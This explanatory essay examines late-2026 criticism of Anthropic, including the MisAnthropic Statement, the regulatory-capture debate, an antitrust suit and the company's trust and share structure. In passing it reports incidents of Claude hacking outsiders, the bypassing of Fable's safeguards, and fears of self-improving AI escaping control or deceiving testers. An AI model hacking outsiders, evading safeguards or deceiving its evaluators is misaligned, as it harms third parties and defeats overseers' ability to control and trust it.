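A much broader group attacked Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the group's three-sentence text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories charge that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, even though it warns that such AI could escape human control and concentrate power. They also accuse it of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

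About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, the Swiss news site Watson reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Soares and the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, also signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that comes to think its own dominance is good for the world.

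This range makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's grievance. It also explains why the statement proposes no remedy, since Verdon and PauseAI could hardly agree on one. The signatures are weaker evidence about Anthropic than they look. Some signatories specialize in AI safety, but winning a Fields Medal doesn't give someone special knowledge of how a company tests its models, and a few signatories have founded AI companies.

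The introduction to the statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing towards superintelligence, but it singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. The complaint is therefore mainly that Anthropic's conduct does not match its words, and it would not apply to a company that raced just as hard without warning anyone. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, goes further and calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies".

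The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which charges that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, lobbied to weaken safety bills, and warns the public about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. The first two charges depend on the details of Anthropic's policies and of the bills.

That charge has good support. The Future of Life Institute points to a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", and to the 2026 prospectus, which discloses that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code. Anthropic also told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The institute cites a report by METR, an independent evaluation group, as evidence that the pursuit of self-improvement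 has nearly doubled the speed of AI development. A doubling inside one company would give every rival a strong reason to try to match it, even though it would not double the pace of the whole field.

None of this contradicts Amodei's stated position that recursive self-improvement should be pursued with great care, "if at all". But it does count against the second premise, because a company that is more careful than its rivals about this danger should be moving towards it more slowly than they are, and Anthropic's own disclosures make it hard to believe that Anthropic is moving more slowly.

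### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

Amodei had responded to several of these charges a month earlier. In October somebody leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, explained that the draft put ideas it had advocated for months into legislative language, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin was unpersuaded and asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. He listed nine things:

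1. It has a team designing its own chips.
2. It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
3. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends enormous amounts of computing power on speeding up its own AI research.
5. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy drops the commitment to slow or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks.
6. It was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding on how it uses models internally.
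7. It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back.
8. After the White House reached accords on advanced AI, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
9. Its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

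In a long reply, Amodei thanked Calvin, wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism "basically every day", and agreed that some of the examples were mistakes. Mowshowitz published the full reply and summarised Amodei's response to each item.

Amodei said the chips, the computing deals, Claude's share of development work and the research spending were ordinary business that predated his September call for a slower pace. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of hypocrisy, but not against a charge of racing, because racing consists of these four things. If he changed his mind about speed in September, his critics can fairly ask which of the four he has since cut back.

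Amodei defended the new version of the scaling policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter to Congress, the comment about second place and the draft bill better, and took responsibility for them. Mowshowitz's impression was that Amodei didn't think this was clearly too many errors, since a company that never makes any is probably too cautious. On second place, Amodei seems to have conceded the wording more than the idea, because he wrote in the same reply that the race to the top works far better from the frontier.

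Amodei answered Calvin's nine items with his own list of things Anthropic had done over the same year that were good for safety but commercially costly. Several cost it sales, including not selling to companies based in China, filtering requests about biology very aggressively, and delaying its Mythos model. He justified the biology filters by citing worrying results in trials of how much models help people with dangerous biology, and possible attempts at weapons work that Anthropic had blocked. Other items were politically risky. Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It also supported export controls, clashed with the US Department of War, and published his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The remaining items were its long reports on its models and a recent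 contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. In his view, these actions far outweigh Calvin's examples.

### What costly choices can prove

Amodei's list does refute the claim that Anthropic never gives up anything for safety. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial and sees no "nefarious schemes" behind them, although he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases.

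The list is weaker as evidence of motive. A sacrifice is evidence that a company puts safety first only if a company that didn't would have been less likely to make it. Suppose a safety-first company would take a given step 90% of the time and an ordinary company 60% of the time. Seeing the step would then multiply the odds that the company is safety-first by 1.5. Nine such steps would multiply the odds by about 38 if they were independent, which would be nearly conclusive. But they aren't independent, because a company willing to make sacrifices for a reputation for safety would probably take most of them. Nine steps are therefore little better than one as evidence against that possibility.

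Refusing Chinese customers loses Anthropic revenue but need not slow its next model. Delaying a release need not slow it either, if the company keeps using the unreleased model in its own research. Critics ask what Anthropic does when safety would mean losing its lead. Zarkesh gives it "a great deal of credit" for more recent decisions to delay its next large training run and move a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Both steps slow its work on capabilities, so they are better evidence on that question than anything on Amodei's October list. How strong this evidence is depends on how long the delay lasts and whether Anthropic keeps to it while a rival catches up.

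Most of these critics' arguments would stand even if Anthropic proved that it sincerely cares about safety and not only money. Soares, Zarkesh and CA23 argue about what Anthropic owes the world, how much it has sped up the race and whether its lead is long enough to use. A company can make real sacrifices and still do badly on all three. The chips and computing deals on Calvin's list show that Anthropic is competing hard, which Amodei does not deny, but they do not show that the world would be safer if it stopped.

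Mowshowitz takes a position between the two sides. He credits Anthropic with bold stands, an unusual governance structure and a safety culture that is relatively strong but, in his view, still inadequate. A company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment", he writes. He argues that which of these matters more depends on whether excellent operations and people who care are enough to make AI safe.

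A customer or researcher choosing among frontier companies needs to know which is the most careful, so "best available" may be enough for them. But a government deciding whether any company should build superintelligence yet needs to know whether the most careful one is careful enough. Anthropic's leaders usually make their case by comparing the company with its rivals, and that comparison cannot answer the government's question.

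## The case that safety talk serves Anthropic's business

Some critics of Anthropic think that it exaggerates AI's dangers, or at least that it does well out of warning about them. Their usual charge is regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules so that they serve it, for instance by burdening its competitors. The charge often combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

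1. Anthropic's leaders don't believe their own warnings.
2. They do believe them, but the belief is convenient because it justifies whatever suits the business.
3. Whatever they believe, the rules they ask for would shut out competitors.

### Sacks's charge

The best-known accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Vice President JD Vance had already suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls.

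That October, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

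Sacks has since made the charge in several forms. On the *All-In* podcast in March 2026, he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips. But he allowed that its motive might be ideology rather than a wish to exclude competitors, as MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. This is a significant concession, because people who act from ideology normally believe what they say.

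He was less generous in September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he told CBS News the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with how quickly Coxon publicly rejected Amodei's account of his motives.

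Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could agree not to build superintelligence. He wrote that they should stop asking for a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for harm their products cause. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also questioned whether METR, the outside evaluator, was independent. If the companies fear what they are building, it is fair to ask why they need anything in return for slowing down. But antitrust law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, and within a week subscribers had sued over an alleged agreement of this kind.

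Sacks returned to costs when Amodei published his proposals for a law on 30 November. The proposals would let the government block the training or release of a model, and would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called these burdens "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models spreading through businesses. This is his best version of the argument because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives.

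Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. If Amodei's stake in Anthropic is a reason to doubt his case for regulation, the same reasoning applies to Sacks's case against it.

### Whether Anthropic believes its warnings

The best evidence of insincerity would be internal documents or private remarks that contradict the public warnings. Sacks seems to rely mostly on who would benefit, which is much weaker evidence.

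In August 2026, the technology investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that several people he trusted had told him Amodei privately predicted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks replied that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The story is hearsay, and even if true, it is evidence of ambition rather than disbelief in AI's dangers, because someone who expects AI to be that powerful has more reason to fear it.

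Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to data centres and making business difficult for AI companies. This fits poorly with the idea that the warnings help Anthropic's business, unless they hurt the whole industry but hurt Anthropic less than its rivals. Trent suggests how that could work, arguing that talk of catastrophe helps Anthropic persuade investors, recruits and lawmakers. Evidence that customers or recruits chose Anthropic because of its warnings would support him, but it would not show that the warnings are false.

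Amodei replied that public hostility to AI comes from a "crisis of trust" that no marketing campaign can fix. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

Anthropic's defenders can also point to the revenue it has given up. Since listing the company's sacrifices in October, Amodei has added two more, a later release schedule for frontier models and a six-week delay in starting to train the next one. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he cited Anthropic's early investment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why. The training delay is the hardest of these to explain as being for show, because if CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is less than a month, six weeks could be enough to lose it.

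The political hostility Anthropic has faced is also evidence that its warnings are sincere. A company that issued warnings to win favour in Washington would have had good reason to stop once they made it a target. In October 2025 a Bloomberg columnist, Lee (2025), was already blaming the company's principles for the hostility in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. A year later, lawmakers and the White House saw the current AI leaders as a growing "political liability", according to Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*. Anthropic kept issuing warnings. It also gained some allies, including the investor Reid Hoffman, who took its side against Sacks, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

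The claim that Anthropic is insincere is the least likely of the three, given the political damage, the lost revenue and Amodei's work on AI risk from 2016. The political damage does not prove sincerity, because a cynical strategy can also backfire, and Anthropic may have cared more about customers or state governments than about this White House.

### Belief that suits the business

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson (2026), who writes the business newsletter *Stratechery*, argues that Anthropic is sincere and that its sincerity helps its business. He begins by sympathising with the cynics. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it called too dangerous to release to the public, mainly because it was skilled at cyberattacks. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Somebody soon found a way around the safeguards, and the US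 government barred foreign nationals from using the two latest models. Anthropic objected to the order but responded by switching both models off for every customer.

Cynics can therefore reasonably ask why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it fought a government that was doing what the company seemed to want. Thompson finds Anthropic's actions quite understandable and thinks the company stands out for how it justifies them. He argues that Anthropic is so sure it puts safety first that it feels free "to aggressively favor its business" and even to defy the government.

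By Thompson's account, Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars on leading models that other developers, mostly Chinese, then distil into free alternatives. If those alternatives become good enough, the leading companies may never recover their costs. That risk gives them a good commercial reason to release their best models soon, whatever they think of the dangers.

If Anthropic believes it is careful, it can then lose its reasons to hold back. If the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and staying there takes revenue, then earning revenue contributes to safety. And if Anthropic understands the dangers better than officials do, resisting their orders can look like the responsible choice. Zarkesh described much the same reasoning from inside the company and thought it dangerous. For Thompson, it is also a source of strength that gives the company "its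 magic".

Thompson partly accepts a more innocent reading of his example. He found Fable extremely impressive and can believe that Mythos was better at finding and exploiting security flaws, in which case the cautious rollout was justified. A company honestly trying to be cautious might also hold a model back for two months and then release it with safeguards.

This claim is hard to test because almost anything Anthropic does can be made to fit it. If the company delays a model, the delay can be called branding, and if it releases one, it can be said to be using its safety talk as a licence to go ahead. The most useful evidence would come from close decisions, where careful outsiders could have chosen either option. If Anthropic settled nearly all of them in favour of its business, that would suggest that its interests influence its beliefs.

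The timing of Anthropic's safety statements is a poor test of whether they are marketing. Quartz said Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's risks might be sincere but called its timing "marketing-grade" because Claude received a product update the same day. Anthropic updates its products so often that this is probably a coincidence.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a better point about Amodei's September essay. He is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown that holds every company to the same pace tends to keep the leader ahead. Karpf reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Sacks, though. He wants regulation but does not want AI companies to police themselves.

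Anthropic's draft AI bill, which leaked in October, is better evidence than any of this because Anthropic chose its contents. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a rival bill already in Congress and read it as a sign that Anthropic had put business interests ahead of safety. That supports the claim that Anthropic's safety talk is a matter of convenience, but it counts against Sacks's view, since a company that wanted strict rules to hold back startups would be unlikely to draft a weak bill.

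The revenue Anthropic has given up only partly answers Thompson. It shows that Anthropic doesn't always favour its business, but his argument holds if the company has a strong tendency to do so. The political damage to Anthropic doesn't answer him at all, since a company so sure of its own judgement is just the kind that would defy the government and suffer for it.

### Whether the rules would shut out competitors

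Even a completely honest company can ask for rules that protect it. An audit or a risk report costs a small company about as much as a large one, so it takes a larger share of the small company's revenue. Suppose complying with a law costs $10 million a year. A startup with $20 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on compliance, while Anthropic, which took in about $33 billion in nine months, would spend at most about 0.03%.

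Amodei's main reply is that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He says these rules exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most capable models. His examples include SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, whose provisions depend on a company having annual revenue of $500 million or more (Frazier, 2026, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). Under such a threshold, the startup in the invented example would pay nothing, and a company just over the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue.

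This is the only one of the three replies that answers the claim about competitors, and how well it does so depends on the threshold. Frazier notes that startups dispute that these exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. One possible reason is that large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier. Trent objects to thresholds based on computing power or training costs, because a $100 million training run is trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a startup. Such a threshold could apply to a new company with almost no revenue that had spent its investors' money on one ambitious model, which is also the kind of company most likely to challenge Anthropic.

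Sacks's point about custom models also depends on the law's scope. If each of a thousand small models needed its own audit, the total cost would be enormous, but a law limited to frontier models would exempt most of them. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Exempting small models weakens the charge of regulatory capture but does not address that danger.

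Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates regulation's effect on competition. He repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and adds that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He admits that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is limited, because opening a restaurant is cheap and only a handful of companies build frontier models. But the price of computing power is the main barrier to entry, and a challenger that has already raised billions of dollars to train a model is unlikely to fail because it has to undergo an audit.

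Delay could matter more than paperwork. Sacks predicts that a federal AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, with models waiting in line for approval. A large company can sell its existing models while it waits, but a startup with one product may run out of money. This worry is more serious now than when Sacks first raised the charge, because Anthropic's requests have changed. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) says that the company had until then concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data on jobs, and that these were not enough. Disclosure rules give officials little power to keep a competitor out, but the power to block a release gives them much more, so the effect on competition depends heavily on which companies the power covers and how quickly officials must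 decide.

Evidence on this claim would come from the wording of the laws, what companies of different sizes spend on compliance, and whether fewer new developers reach the frontier once the laws apply. Anthropic's lost sales and its disputes with the White House are not evidence for or against it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

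The alleged agreement took place mostly on 12 September, the day the other three companies' leaders backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours from start to finish. The case is legally difficult because antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, and several executives can express the same opinion in public without agreeing to anything. Amodei had seen the antitrust risk, and his essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, which may help the subscribers' case.

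The plaintiffs do not say the danger is exaggerated. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The subscribers' case, like the claim about competitors, concerns effects and not sincerity, but the injured party is different. Sacks worries about startups, which might gain if the four leaders slowed down and gave them time to catch up. The leaders would be protected from that only if a law slowed the startups too. Subscribers lose with or without such a law, because they pay the same fee for a model that improves more slowly. Exempting small companies would not address their complaint, and evidence that Anthropic gave up revenue by slowing down might even help their case.

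No court appears to have ruled on the suit as of early December 2026. If it survives long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal documents, the documents could also show what the companies' leaders say privately about the danger.

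## Whether the legal structure can put safety before profit

Amodei's promise at the Nasdaq depends on Anthropic's leaders continuing to mean it. A legal structure can be more durable, because directors or a court can enforce it after the leaders change their minds. Delaware law sets which interests Anthropic's directors have to weigh. A trust elects most of those directors, and since November 2026 the seven founders have controlled the ordinary shareholder vote.

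### The directors' duty to balance

Anthropic noted in a 2023 statement on its governance that only the shareholders of an ordinary company can elect directors, remove them or sue them for neglecting their duties, and that companies often pay directors in shares. These arrangements push directors towards the shareholders' financial interests. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may depart from those interests for the public's sake.

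The law on public benefit corporations requires directors to balance shareholders' interests, the public purpose and the interests of the people affected, but it does not rank the three or specify how much weight each should get. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve.

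The duty to weigh profit against safety protects a board that wants to put safety first, but it does little to make a board do so. Suppose tests suggest that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and the board holds it back, giving up $5 billion in earnings. If a shareholder sues over the lost profit, the directors will very probably win by showing that they weighed the profit against the danger. If the board instead releases the model with safeguards it considers adequate, and a shareholder who thinks this reckless sues, the directors can use the same defense and will probably win again.

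Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. Under the statute, the company's stated purpose does not give directors a duty to members of the public. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with Claude might have some other claim against Anthropic, but could not sue its directors for failing to balance. Shareholders who sue must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

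The November listing therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. In May, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. At the offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares, worth about $2 million, would be enough. A few investors could afford that together, whether they are safety-minded or think Anthropic is too cautious.

Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 statement that the corporate form makes it "legally permissible" for directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to serve it. The trust is meant to provide both the accountability and the incentive.

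### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust began as a committee that Anthropic wrote into its first investment documents in 2021, and took its present form in 2023. It is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances the same three interests responsibly.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. A director who could be removed for ignoring a safety test, and not just for missing a sales target, has more reason to take safety seriously. Anthropic designed the trust for extreme events and does not expect it to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. One example it gave was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting being first to market above everything else.

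Trustees also advise the leadership on AI's risks and effects on society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The charter in force before the listing entitled them to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly, by persuading the directors or replacing them. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the October filing.

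Under the 2023 terms, the trust would elect more directors as time passed and Anthropic raised money, and would elect a majority within four years. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, and that the final prospectus preserves that right. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote.

The trust was entitled to elect four directors, a majority of the board, but for more than four months it had only three. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), went through the board seat by seat in early October. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the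 chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided an evenly split vote during those months, though the trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

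The first five were:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute;
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global health charity;
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center and one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback;
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruism organisation.

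Of the earlier trustees, only Shah, who chairs the trust, remained in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was vacant.

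Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July. He led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for research on banks' role in such crises. Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help Anthropic anticipate how advanced AI affects workers and economies. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) called him a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. Stubbs joined in October, less than three weeks after Harvard announced that he was stepping down as an adviser on generative AI. In that job he had helped staff get access to leading models, including Claude.

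The October filing still says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three well. Stubbs knows the technology as an adviser and a scientist, but unlike Christiano, none of the four has made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

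The trust's choice of directors supports that judgement. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors, and Kreps ran a data software company. They may be very good at noticing when managers are hiding a problem. Narasimhan also has long experience with products that companies must show are safe before selling them. But judging whether a model is deceiving its testers takes technical training, and trustees and directors without it would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators.

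### Five kinds of share

The October filing divides Anthropic's stock into five classes, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
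| T | The trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors | No |

Zinner reports that after the listing Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google about 13.4%, both in Class N shares. These shares carry no vote on general matters, so the two companies' influence is more likely to come from contracts. Suppliers' agreements set out when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that these terms don't show that any supplier has used such rights to pressure the company.

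Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own about a tenth of the company. But the Class F share gives them a majority of the general vote, and issuing more stock cannot dilute that majority. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say in how to cast the Class F vote. All seven have pledged to give away 80%, which they could do without losing control.

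Extra votes for founders are not unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's share structure copies one at the software company Palantir, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026). Anthropic differs in that its founders' voting majority does not let them elect most of the board.

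The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A draft of the filing that Reuters saw in September also counted founders' successors, which could make the arrangement last much longer. The draft provided for removing a founder who quits, dies or sells too many shares, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over if enough of them leave.

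### Two conflicts worked through

Suppose a shareholder proposes a binding resolution that Anthropic stop its research on recursive self-improvement until outside evaluators approve it. Every ordinary shareholder votes for the resolution, and the founders vote against it. The resolution fails because the ordinary shareholders have at most 49.9% of the votes. According to the filing, buyers of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. They also could not force Anthropic to release its models faster, even if they all voted for it.

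There is an exception when the founders are split, because a majority of them, currently four, must agree on how to cast the Class F vote. If three favour the resolution, three oppose it and one refuses to choose, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, and a resolution with 90% support among Class A holders passes easily. The majority needed shrinks as founders leave, so if only three remained, two of them could outvote every other shareholder.

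Now suppose that the founders want to release a model and the trustees think it too dangerous. The conflict could go through several steps:

1. The trustees advise the company's leaders to wait, and the leaders refuse.
2. The trust's four directors vote against the release. If they stay united, they outvote the other three.
3. If one of the four sides with the founders, the trustees can remove that director and elect another.
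4. The board, which supervises management, orders the chief executive to hold the model back and can replace him if he refuses.
5. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to change the trust's directors. They can accept the decision or try to overrule the trust.

The trust's formal position is strong until the last step, but it needs all four seats filled with people who agree. Zinner notes that one of the four requires an additional approval. If that seat were empty, the board could again split three against three. The trustees also need to learn about the danger in time, because replacing a director could take weeks and a company can release a model in a day.

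If the founders wanted to delay a model for safety and the trust's four directors wanted to release it, the directors would win that vote too. The Class F share protects the founders from shareholders but not from the board, so their decision to put safety first is secure only while the trust does not object.

### Overruling the trust

Anthropic has always given shareholders a way to bypass the trustees. The 2023 statement described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not say how large it was. It justified the provisions by saying that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such a thing right the first time.

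This argument is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors could drift from the trust's purpose, and somebody should be able to correct that. But shareholders could also use the provision to get rid of a good trust that is in their way.

The charter in force before the listing did not contain the override. loops found that turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes, and inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in its trust agreement. That agreement was not public at the time, and neither was a separate voting agreement, which loops thought might constrain how the trust appointed directors. Outsiders could therefore see how many directors the trust elected but not how freely it chose them. loops urged Anthropic to publish both documents and expected that the listing might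 make them public.

Under the October filing, the founders and employees have a way to overrule the trust, which Mowshowitz lists among his main conclusions. On his reading, the founders need the employees' support to do it, so the employees' Class E shares, which have no financial value, could be decisive. Before the filing, Business Standard had described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

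Whether this makes the trust weak depends on what employees want and how large a majority of them the founders need. If a bare majority is enough, the trust can do little that the founders and just over half the staff strongly oppose. If the founders need support from nearly all employees, the trust could survive a serious dispute if it had a good case.

There are reasons to expect either outcome from the employees. Many joined Anthropic because of its safety mission, they understand the technology better than the trustees do, and some would probably know about a dangerous test result before the board did. But they also own stock worth an estimated $44 million each on average. If the trust blocked an important release, they could become much poorer, so they have a large financial stake in how they judge the trust.

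### Founders as a shield against investors

The case for the founders' special votes is that, without them, investors could elect directors who promised to stop delaying models for safety. A delay costs money now, while the disaster it prevents might never have happened anyway, so investors can easily see the cost but not the benefit. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

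In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and could reduce the value of Class A shares. The warning is honest, and it also helps Anthropic, because people who bought shares after reading it would find it harder to complain that a safety delay had surprised them. It leaves the directors free to make decisions that cost the company money but doesn't require them to.

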